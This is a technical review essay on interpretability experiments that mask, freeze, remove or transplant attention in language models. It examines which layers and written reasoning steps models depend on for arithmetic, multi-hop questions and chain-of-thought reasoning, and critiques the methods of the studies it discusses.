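In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) looked for the layer from which the current token no longer needs any of the other tokens, whereas a sliding window shows when one particular connection matters. They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, on naming the capitals of 194 countries, answering questions about a given paragraph, and summarizing news articles. These models did very badly at arithmetic, so the researchers used Llemma-7B, a model adapted for mathematics, for sums such as "1+2+3=". Llemma still solved only about 80% of the sums with two numbers and 50% of those with three.

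In the noise test, they replaced the residual states of all earlier tokens after layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the entries of each state, and then ran the later layers on the altered states. In the freezing test, they held the earlier tokens' states at their layer-$k$ values, so every later layer read those values. This differs from attention freezing, which holds the attention weights fixed. In a third test, they skipped the attention blocks in all layers from $k$ upwards and left only the MLPs. The table gives the layers in which each intervention left accuracy close to normal.

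| | Capitals | Single-digit sums | Questions about a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tokens frozen | Top half | Top half | Llama2 from about layer 20, Yi from 25, Mistral from 30 |
| Earlier tokens replaced by noise | About the top 30% | About the top 10% | Llama2 from about layer 25; Yi and Mistral never fully |
| Attention skipped | About the top 30% | Nowhere | Llama2 from about layer 27; Yi and Mistral never fully |

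On capitals, accuracy stayed near chance when the intervention began below a certain layer and rose steeply when it began above that layer. The layer ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama2, to 25, for shuffling in Yi. On sums, accuracy under noise rose gradually as the starting layer got deeper.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the state at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the state at "France" from another prompt, taken at the same layer. In the lower two thirds of the network, the swap made the models answer "Paris". In the top third, they still answered "Rome".

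From these results, they propose that the model works in two stages, with the lower layers gathering information from earlier tokens and the upper layers mainly processing it at the current position.

### What robustness in late layers means

Naming a capital depends on attention, despite the late-layer results, because only attention can bring the country's identity to the answer position. If a swap at the country's position after layer 10 changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", attention must have carried the new country's identity there in a later layer. If the same swap after layer 25 leaves the answer at "Rome", whatever the model needed had already left the country's position by then. Together, the two results would place the transfer between layers 10 and 25.

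The swap alone doesn't show where the information went. A relay token, such as the question mark after "Italy", might hold a copy for the answer position to read later. The noise test rules this out because it destroys the states of all earlier tokens, including relays. Noise left the capital unchanged in roughly the same layers where the swap had no effect, so by that depth the answer position already held the information needed to produce the capital. A researcher who disabled attention only in those layers would see no change in the answer, because attention in earlier layers had already moved the information there.

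None of these tests isolates the effect of the attention weights. Replacing the states changes both keys and values, as state patching does, so accuracy could drop because heads attend to different tokens or because the content they read is corrupted. Freezing also changes keys and values, since each layer receives states from a different depth than it was trained on. The current token can still attend to the frozen states through the last layer. So if accuracy holds under freezing, the earlier tokens need no further processing, but the current token may still need to read them in later layers.

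### Why arithmetic is more fragile

The difference between freezing states and replacing them with noise matters most for the sums. From about layer 16, the states at the numbers no longer had to change, but replacing them with noise still did damage almost up to the last layer. Information from the numbers apparently kept reaching the answer position after the numbers' own processing had finished, about halfway through the network.

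Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that a model has to use attention throughout its layers to compute a sum, because the answer depends on every number and sign, and a small error in any of them gives a different digit. A question about a capital depends on only one country, and a rough indication of that country may be enough to identify the right city.

Their noise results show that this explanation is incomplete. Replacing the numbers with random vectors in the top 10% of layers did no harm, so the answer position no longer needed anything from them. Yet skipping attention in the same layers reduced accuracy to chance, so it must have removed something other than information about the sum from earlier tokens. It may have removed what a position reads from itself, which noise in the other positions leaves intact. The choice of model may also matter, since Llemma did only the sums and the other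 three models did only the other tasks.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) used a less disruptive test and got very different results for arithmetic. They looked for the least attention Llama-3-8B needed to solve problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 without writing out any steps. They always let each position attend to itself and to the first token, which serves as an attention sink, because removing attention to the first token had severely reduced performance.

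They built a reduced version of the model in three parts, counting its 32 layers from zero:

1. For layers 0 to 14, they replaced each token's state with its average over other problems that had the same token in the same place. The state at 42 could still encode "42, the first number in a calculation", but nothing about the other numbers.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last position could read all the others, and the others could read only themselves and the first token.
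3. From layer 17 upwards, the last position could no longer read the numbers either.

On sums of three numbers, this version solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. Two layers of reading were enough, and the remaining 15 computed the result at the last position, where the correct answer became readable around layer 24. This is a clear example of the two-stage account. It also suggests that much of the damage in Llemma came from the way Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed attention, although the two models may also work differently.

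Mamidanna and colleagues then tested which layers are necessary in the intact model by masking the last position's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Masking layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of problem, and masking layer 16 did so on all but two types. Layer 13 also mattered for problems of the form A − B − C. Yet the reduced version, in which no number could influence another position before layer 15, solved 99.5% of the A − B − C problems that the full model solved. A layer can therefore be necessary in the intact model even though a version without its contribution can solve the same problem. Mamidanna and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

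Attention in the early layers also contributes. When layers 0 to 14 had their attention masked instead of replaced with averages, the reduced version solved no problems. The averages preserve general information about the context, such as that the text is a calculation, while masking removes both this information and the specific numbers. A drop in accuracy after masking early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model was already combining the numbers there.

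The short reading stage also depended on how the problem was worded. The reduced version worked on "The sum of 3 and 4 is" but solved only 0.5% of additions phrased as a story about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1% of those written as Python code. The full model solved over 99% of both. In a story, the model has to work out which operation to perform, which probably involves other exchanges between tokens. Older models needed a longer reading stage even for bare sums. GPT-J needed about eight layers, and even then its reduced version solved only 65% of the two-number additions that the full model solved.

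### Questions that combine several facts

A question such as "Who is the wife of the director of this film?" requires an intermediate result, the director, which researchers call the bridge entity. There is evidence that models handle such questions in two ways. In some cases the model identifies the director at an earlier position, and attention has to carry this result to a later position before the second step can begin. When the model instead does both steps at the answer position, it can stop relying on attention at an earlier layer.

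In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts and on queries made of an entity followed by two relations. They could read the bridge entity at the first relation's position by layer 5. The layers above then had to move it to the second relation's position, where the model predicts the answer. A fixed linear transformation of the layer-5 state reproduced the final state almost exactly for queries about a single fact, but not for two-step queries. The same upper layers thus merely transformed a finished result for single-fact queries but still gathered information for two-step queries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they masked attention using Geva and colleagues' method.

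*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes the other arrangement, in models trained on questions with up to four steps. Only the last token before the answer consistently held all the bridge entities. The models relied on shallower layers for the first entities and deeper layers for the later ones. Attention could bring the question's contents to that last position, where the model could look up each entity in turn.

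Models with ordinary training seem less orderly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted residual states from multi-step questions into a second prompt and checked which entities the model then named. On four-step questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only between layers 5 and 6. If the model computed strictly step by step, the bridge entity would become readable first.

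Liu and colleagues infer that shallow MLPs recall many possibly relevant facts at once and that deeper attention layers select among them. The early appearance of the final entity doesn't prove that the model had solved the question by layer 4, because an answer can be readable without the model relying on it. If their account is right, "gather first, process later" is too simple for such questions, because late attention still has to select the answer.

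### When the model writes out its reasoning

For written reasoning, the evidence fits a special role for the middle layers but does not show that the model can do without late attention. One reason for caution is that each new token starts a new forward pass, which would have to repeat both stages, so small losses accumulate. If removing late attention caused a fatal mistake at 1% of tokens, a 200-token solution would avoid such mistakes with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The same damage would be hard to detect in a test with one-token answers.

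Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results on news summaries are consistent with this. Replacing earlier tokens with noise substantially lowered Llama2's and Mistral's scores even in the top layers, where Llama2 had tolerated noise when giving short answers. But Yi still reached its normal score with noise in the top layers, so long outputs do not always reveal such damage.

Most evidence that models can work without some of their attention layers comes from tasks with short answers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 32 or 36 layers. They started with the layers that changed their input least, most of which were late in the network. Removing eight layers lowered Llama-2's accuracy only from 76.3% to 74.2% on easy science questions and from 77.7% to 76.5% on yes-or-no questions.

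All eight tasks ask the model to choose among two to four options, and not every stable score is informative. On one test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, Llama-2 scored 49.4% before any removal, no better than guessing, so removing attention layers could hardly lower its score. Because the removed layers were the least active ones, the results show that some attention layers are redundant on these tasks, but not that every late layer is.

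Experiments on mathematical reasoning more often remove entire layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports on versions of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, including ones trained by reinforcement learning or on the outputs of stronger reasoning models. Disabling one critical layer lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on trivia questions were 10% to 30%.

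The location of the vulnerable layers varied between models. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing a layer near the middle of Llama, or a deeper one in Qwen, often made the model fail at simple calculations. It failed even when the answer to a question such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" was a single token, so errors accumulating over a long text cannot be the whole explanation. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested a Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When this model wrote out a chain of thought, it was most vulnerable in its early and middle layers. Its deeper layers were slightly more robust than those of the original Llama.

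Removing a whole layer also removes its MLP, which may cause most of the drop in performance. Tropeano and colleagues cite a comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues in which Mistral's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam stayed above 60% after it lost up to 12 attention layers, but fell below 30% after it lost only four MLPs. If removing a particular layer harms mathematical performance, that is therefore not, by itself, evidence about attention.

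Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tried to follow the effects of a missing layer through the rest of the network while models solved GSM8K problems. They studied Qwen3 models of three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B. If $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\tilde{\Delta}_l^{(s)}$ is what it adds when an earlier layer $s$ is missing, the disturbance is

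$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l^{(s)} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}.$$

A value of 0.3 means that the change in layer $l$'s contribution is 30% as long as the original contribution. Skipping a middle layer generally caused the largest disturbances, even when the layer was skipped only while the model processed the question and restored before the model began to write. The disturbance could then reach later tokens only through attention to the question's stored keys and values, or through changes in the text the model had written. This suggests that the model uses what the middle layers computed at the question when it processes later tokens.

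These layer tests skipped attention and MLP together, and they measured changes in later layers, not in answers. A layer's contribution can change a lot without changing the answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested attention alone only by removing heads. They ranked heads by a statistical measure of whether pairs of heads jointly carry information that neither carries alone. In Qwen3-8B, the high-ranking heads lay mostly in the middle layers. Removing high-ranking heads first lowered GSM8K accuracy fastest, removing random heads lowered it more slowly, and removing low-ranking heads lowered it least. This ordering held in all five models. But high-ranking heads tend to differ from the others in both depth and statistical role, so the experiment doesn't show that attention in the middle layers matters because of its depth.

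The attention weights of reasoning models point to a similar depth. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The heads through which the final answer attends most to the preceding reasoning were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of the 32-layer Llama version and layers 14 to 22 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. This finding comes from observing the weights, not from an intervention such as masking the written steps.

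Attention alone has been tested layer by layer over long outputs in robot control, where a model has to produce a long series of correct movements. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked attention in two models that receive camera images and a written instruction, and counted how often each completed ten simulated tasks. One model, π0.5, normally succeeded in 93.5% of attempts. Masking its attention to the images in the layers around the most vulnerable one reduced this to 4%, and the damage was confined to a narrow band of layers. The other model, OpenVLA, normally succeeded in 58% of attempts, and masking its attention to the text at any of several depths reduced this to zero. Robot control differs from verbal reasoning, and the two models have different designs, but the results suggest that the critical layers in one model may not be critical in another.

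## Experiments that block attention to written steps or remove heads

Disabling attention in different layers shows how deep in the network a model still depends on attention to other tokens, but not which written reasoning steps it uses. To identify those steps, researchers mask attention to individual steps or remove the heads that attend to them. Masking a step changes the model's later predictions, and removing enough heads lowers its accuracy considerably. But neither intervention isolates the effect of the attention weights, because both also block the step's content from reaching later tokens. The amount of attention a step receives is also only weakly correlated with the size of its effect.

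### Three measures of a step's importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared three measures of how much each sentence in a chain of thought matters. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

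Their first measure, resampling, needs no access to the inside of the network. For each sentence $S_i$, the researchers cut the solution off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They also generated 100 continuations with the sentence left in place. From the first group they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning, and compared the final answers of the two groups:

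$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the original sentence is present and $A'$ is the answer when the model has written something else.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. It then wrote that it could instead convert the number to decimal and work out the number of binary digits from there, which led it to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers resampled this sentence, the model sometimes proposed converting the first few digits directly and got a wrong answer. The sentence had the highest importance of any in the solution, although it contains no calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence to get an answer, didn't detect this importance, probably because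 the model had not yet done the conversion.

Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important by this measure than calculations or recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The second measure uses attention weights. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, excluding its closest neighbours. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A head's kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the concentration is a fairly stable property of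 the head. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

Receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences that involved planning, doubting or checking, and resampling gave similar results. But the two methods agreed only weakly on individual sentences. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences under resampling averaged 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions.

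A sentence's position also affects its score. Competing with more earlier sentences for attention lowers a later sentence's score, but being closer on average to the sentences that follow raises it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position explains their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

### Blocking all attention to one sentence

Attention weights alone cannot establish that a sentence caused anything, so Bogdan and colleagues used an intervention for their third measure. They ran the model over its own finished solution while masking attention from all later tokens to one sentence, in every layer and head. At each later token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the mask. The effect on a later sentence is the average of the logarithms of these divergences over its tokens.

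Blocking all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every layer, is more thorough than masking only the answer position's attention, because no later token can copy from the sentence and relay its content to the answer. But the later text stays the same, including anything the model wrote because of the masked sentence. Suppose a solution contains "604 + 40 = 644", then "So we have 644 so far", then "644 + 3 = 647". Masking the first sentence may barely affect the third, because the model can still read 644 in the second. Masking is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through intermediate sentences.

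In the base-16 problem, the strongest effects were between sentences that were far apart but logically connected. Masking the sentence in which the model decided to check its first answer affected the sentence reporting the conflicting result of 19 and a much later one explaining that leading zeros do not count.

To validate the method, Bogdan and colleagues compared its results with each sentence's effect on each later sentence, as measured by resampling. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions and averaged 0.20. It averaged 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should be more prominent. The researchers consider these correlations substantial because the two measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy.

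But even a correlation of 0.34 means one ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Some of the agreement may also reflect distance. Using a different method, Wei and colleagues found that a step's influence falls steeply over the next few steps and then levels off. If masking and resampling both produce larger effects on nearby sentences, their results will correlate even if they rank equally distant sentences differently. Calculating the correlation separately for each distance would remove this effect.

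### The assumptions behind the masking method

Bogdan and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the model's predictions for individual tokens accurately capture what a sentence means. This is doubtful because a sentence's meaning can depend on a single token. For example, masking an earlier step could affect two 20-token sentences differently. In the first, it changes only the prediction of a crucial digit, with a divergence of 2 at that token and 0.001 at each of the others. In the second, it slightly changes the expected wording throughout, with a divergence of 0.1 at every token. The ordinary averages are almost identical, at 0.101 and 0.100. But averaging the logarithms, as the paper specifies, is equivalent to comparing 0.0015 with 0.1, so the second sentence appears to depend far more on the masked step.

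Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters in practice. They noticed that the published code for *Thought Anchors* omits the logarithm, and they tested both versions on GSM8K. To score each version, they removed the steps it ranked as most important for a later step and measured how far the log probability of the later step fell. The version without the logarithm scored higher for all four models they tested. The difference was largest in Qwen3-8B, where it scored 161 and the version with the logarithm scored 99.

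Wei and colleagues' own method, AttriCoT, uses log probability instead of KL divergence. It scored higher still in all four models, though only slightly in Qwen3-8B, where it scored 167. This comparison favours AttriCoT because the scoring also uses log probability. Wei and colleagues deleted steps from the text in both methods, so their results are evidence about the choice of KL divergence and not about attention masking.

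The second assumption is that suppressing attention does not distort the model's behaviour by creating a situation unlike any in its training. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation. A model that reads "so this equals 19" but cannot attend to whatever "this" refers to may become uncertain about everything that follows. Part of the measured effect could therefore be a reaction to the gap. Masking an unrelated sentence that receives a similar amount of attention would help to estimate how large that part is. Resampling does not interfere with the network, so its agreement with masking supports the masking method, but a correlation of 0.20 is too weak to settle whether masking distorts the model's behaviour.

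### Masking one layer or many tokens

Running the full model for every masked step takes a lot of compute, so Wei and colleagues tried an approximation that needs less. They set the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer and recalculated that layer's attention output. They then passed this output through the layer's MLP and converted the result directly into predictions, skipping all higher layers.

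The approximation reuses the keys and values of later tokens from the unaltered run. But if the step were absent, those tokens would have different residual states, and therefore different keys and values. Wei and colleagues call these differences second-order effects and neglect them. As a result, the altered layer can still read the step's content from any later token that copied it in a lower layer.

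On GSM8K, the approximation's best scores were 35% to 51% of those of AttriCoT, which reruns the whole network. The best layer to alter was halfway up the network in one model and about three quarters of the way up in two others. These results suggest that a step's influence does not pass mainly through direct attention in one layer. They are not conclusive, because skipping the higher layers also discards the processing that normally follows. The researchers fine-tuned the shortened network on ten examples to compensate, but this improved the best score for only one of the four models.

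Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, took routes through several tokens into account. They treat each token as a point in a network and use average attention weights as the strengths of the links between points. If $W_{ik}$ is the attention that a later token $k$ gives to token $i$, then the influence of $i$ that can reach the answer is

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k).$$

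The share of token $i$'s influence that passes through token $k$ is $W_{ik}h(k)/h(i)$. Suppose token $i$ receives attention of 0.3 from a token with $h = 0.1$, and attention of 0.1 from a token with $h = 0.6$. Then $h(i) = 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09$, and two thirds of token $i$'s influence passes through the second token, although the first gives it three times as much attention. Dong and colleagues start a fixed amount of flow at the question, divide it according to these shares, and measure how much passes through each token on the way to the answer.

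High-flow tokens were mostly punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names, while low-flow tokens were mostly ordinary nouns and verbs. To test whether the difference matters, the researchers masked attention to 20% of the tokens in GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base and had the model generate its answers again.

| Tokens masked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
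|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Masking high-flow tokens clearly did the most damage, so a ranking derived from attention weights can help predict which tokens a model depends on. Dong and colleagues also conclude that these tokens form the backbone of the model's reasoning. That conclusion is less certain because the control masks the same number of random tokens without matching the amount of attention they receive, so masking high-flow tokens probably removes much more attention. Punctuation and line breaks may also act as attention sinks, which models can need for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning.

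The effect on correctness was also much smaller than the effect on answers. When an answer changes but its correctness doesn't, both the old and new answers must be wrong. Assuming that both columns give shares of the same set of problems, about two thirds of the answer changes caused by masking high-flow tokens replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Redundancy among written steps

A step can be useful without being necessary. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) reports that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect. This is likely because the chain of thought contains several routes to the answer. A model might calculate 204 + 443 in stages and then check the result by adding the hundreds, tens and units separately. Deleting a step from either calculation leaves the other intact, so each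 step appears unimportant when tested on its own.

For this reason, Nikankin and colleagues removed many steps together. They studied five reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, on two sets of mathematical problems, and kept only problems that a model usually failed without written reasoning. They deleted sentences that gave away the answer by themselves and cut each chain of reasoning off at the earliest point from which the model could answer correctly. They then removed the remaining steps one after another, restoring a step if removing it lowered the success rate below four out of five attempts or left text that the model was too unlikely to have written.

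The steps that remained made up between 18% and 31% of the shortened chain, depending on the model and the problems. On one problem set, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 96 steps on average. When the end of the chain was cut off, the model needed roughly the first 62 steps to reach the answer, but keeping about 14 of those was enough.

The order of removal made little difference. The researchers tried removing the steps with the least influence on later steps first, using the network's gradients to estimate influence. Removing steps in random order left a set that was 2 to 4 percentage points larger in nine of the ten comparisons and smaller in the tenth. This may be because many different selections of steps suffice, but random removal may also leave much the same steps.

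The final set is built so that removing any single step breaks one of the two conditions. The same step may be dispensable in the full chain, where other steps can replace it. Its importance depends on which other steps are present, just as a backup attention head can seem irrelevant until the main heads are removed. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has this problem, since several earlier sentences may each be enough to produce a later one. A weak effect from masking one sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use it.

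Nikankin and colleagues also found that the model's internal states contain information about which steps can be removed. They trained a small classifier on the states at each step, before the model had processed any later text. It distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, reached at most 60%. This does not establish that the information affects which steps the model attends to.

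### Removing heads

Researchers can also remove the heads that appear to read a step, instead of masking the step itself. Bogdan and colleagues did this for receiver heads on 32 MATH problems, running the model 16 times on each. Receiver heads are more common in late layers, so for comparison they removed as many other heads from each layer as they had removed receiver heads. Removing 128 of the model's 1,920 heads did not significantly change accuracy in either case. The table gives the accuracy after larger removals.

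| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Other heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference between removing receiver heads and removing other heads was statistically significant only when 512 heads were removed, more than a quarter of the total. Removing 512 other heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, and removing 512 receiver heads instead lowered it by a further 9.6, so nearly three quarters of the drop did not depend on whether the heads were receivers. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because receiver heads made up more than half of some late layers and the comparison group had to include a few of them.

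The researchers suggest that accuracy drops little after small removals because long solutions give the model many chances to correct its mistakes. Self-repair within each forward pass could also contribute.

Park and colleagues instead chose heads that become important only after a model has been trained for reasoning, which they call emergent heads. In both the original model and the trained one, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the model's output, and kept the connections with the highest scores. A head counted as emergent if it was part of the trained model's set but not the original's.

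These scores come from contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. The method may therefore pick out heads that produce the style of a reasoning model, whether or not they help to solve the problem.

Removing emergent heads had inconsistent results. Park and colleagues write that it consistently lowers performance, but while scores fell in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, they rose on three of the four benchmarks in the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 40% to 53.3%. Removing the heads associated with trivia questions reduced the smaller model's score to zero but raised the larger model's score on this competition to 50%. The competition set has only 30 problems, so these are gains of four and three problems, and both may be due to chance.

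The effects were larger in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training on written solutions, where removing about ten emergent heads lowered every benchmark score sharply, often almost to zero. But the scores would also fall this way if the model could no longer write coherent text.

Reducing the output of attention heads can also raise accuracy on some problems and lower it on others. When the researchers halved the output of heads that had emerged early in reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on the 2024 AIME but rose from 56% to 63% on MATH.

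Whether a head seems useful can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off and removed heads that seemed to be active only in that mode. Accuracy rose on four of five benchmarks, but the intact model did slightly better when given up to 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The researchers suggest that these heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model find different solutions over many attempts.

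### Why removing a head does not test its attention weights

A head's output combines the attention weights with the values it reads, and removing the head deletes both. Suppose a head at the equals sign in "644 + 3 =" gives a weight of 0.9 to the token 644 and 0.1 to the first token in the text. Its output is

$$o = (0.9\,v_{644} + 0.1\,v_{\text{first}})\,W_O.$$

Removing the head sets $o$ to zero, so the head delivers nothing about 644. Making the weights equal instead would reduce the contribution from 644 from $0.9\,v_{644}$ to $0.5\,v_{644}$, which is 56% of its original size. That may be enough for the model to calculate 647. If the model fails only when the head is removed, it needs the content the head supplies but not this exact distribution of attention.

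Removing a head also affects every position where it operates. A receiver head that concentrates on a planning sentence may also read the question or copy variable names elsewhere in the solution. If accuracy drops after the head is removed, the loss of any of these functions could be the cause. The results therefore suggest that receiver heads are useful, but do not establish that their attention to important sentences is the reason.

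Masking is more specific than removing a head because it can block attention to one sentence and let the head attend to the rest of the text. But it still prevents that sentence's content from reaching later tokens through the head.

### Does a large attention weight mean a large effect?

Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) summarizes the early exchange. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that altering the attention weights of text classifiers often had little effect on their predictions, and concluded that the weights do not faithfully explain those predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this result does not fully rule out an explanatory role for attention. Most of this work was on models that classify text rather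 than generate it.

Dangal and Shakya tested whether giving more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens, would help four generative models use earlier text. The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. The study did not test reasoning. Before the softmax, they added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token, in all layers and heads. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%.

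GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, though this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at long ones, with a net effect of about zero.

The change in attention was smaller than the size of $\delta$ would suggest. If function tokens receive a share $F$ of a head's attention, adding $\delta$ to their scores multiplies each of their weights by

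$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1 + F(e^{\delta}-1)}.$$

With $\delta = 2$ and $F = 0.5$, the weights should rise by 76%. An increase of about 20% means either function tokens already received around 80% of the attention or the model's other scores shifted and offset part of the change. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, so it may have been smaller at the longer distances where they looked for a benefit.

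In a second experiment, each text contained four statements with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the relevant statement 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what one would expect from the models' attention. Yet attention declined more steeply with distance in the LLaMA model, so one would expect it to do worse if the decline mattered. A better argument for their view is that both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower. But the statements were also farther apart at those distances, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

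A token's residual state can affect other positions only if some head attends to it. Dangal and Shakya therefore can't separate the two when they conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their residual states and not through the attention they receive. Their experiment shows that *additional* attention to these tokens helped little. Raising a weight from 0.6 to 0.7 slightly increases the token's contribution to the head's output, whereas lowering it to zero removes that contribution. The first change can therefore have little effect even if the model depends on the connection.

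## Freezing or transplanting attention patterns

Freezing or transplanting attention weights separates the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what it copies, which masking a step or removing a head cannot do. In these experiments, the weights have a large effect when the text contains conflicting numbers or answer options and the model must use one. They usually have a much smaller effect when researchers swap the state of a single word or add the same vector at every position.

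### One altered digit in a written sum

The most direct evidence about written reasoning comes from Kang and colleagues, who followed up their test of altered digits in gpt-oss-20b by controlling the model's attention. They focused on the second addition in the chain. In "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 =", the number 604 appears twice, as the result of the first addition and as the start of the second. When they altered only the second copy, for example to 704, the model gave the sum for the altered number (here 744) in 21.1% of the 256 problems.

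Kang and colleagues suspected that the alteration had changed which parts of the text the model attended to, so they ran the model on 20 further addition problems without any alteration and recorded the attention patterns. All the problems follow the same format, so their positions line up. They then imposed each recorded pattern on each of the 256 altered problems, which gave 5,120 runs. With these patterns, the altered digit determined the result 73.3% of the time, more than three times as often as before.

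Imposing attention weights from a different problem might disrupt the model regardless of where they direct its attention. To control for this, the researchers also imposed patterns recorded from altered versions of the 20 problems. The rate was then 14.7%, not far from the 21.1% with free attention. The main experiment and the control both use transplanted patterns, so the difference between their rates, 58.6 percentage points, is the fairest measure of what the attention weights contribute.

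The borrowed attention patterns came from problems with other digits and contained no information about 704, yet the model usually wrote the exact sum that follows from it. The digits must therefore have come from the residual states of the altered text, and the attention weights determined whether the model used them.

### Where in the network the conflict registers

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model compute attention normally and introduced the altered number partway through the network. One layer at a time, they replaced the residual state at the number's position with the state from a run in which the altered number was correct. For 704, such a run would solve 204 + 543. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while those in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum unchanged.

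The failure in the last few layers has the familiar explanation that information about the number has probably already reached the equals sign by then. The failure in the earliest layers is more informative. A number that enters there passes through several layers alongside text that contradicts it, whereas a state inserted at layer 5 or above has already passed through those layers in a text without the contradiction.

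The early layers could matter in two ways. Later positions might compare the number's early states with the rest of the text, or the number's own residual stream might come to carry some sign of the conflict. To find out which, the researchers replaced the states in all layers up to a given one, so that no later position could read the original number from the early layers. The results looked much the same, which favours the second explanation. Kang and colleagues place the change in the residual stream at around layer 4 or 5.

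They conclude that the model detects the problem early and then shifts its attention away from the altered number. If so, a difference in the residual stream changes the attention weights, and those weights determine which number reaches the answer position.

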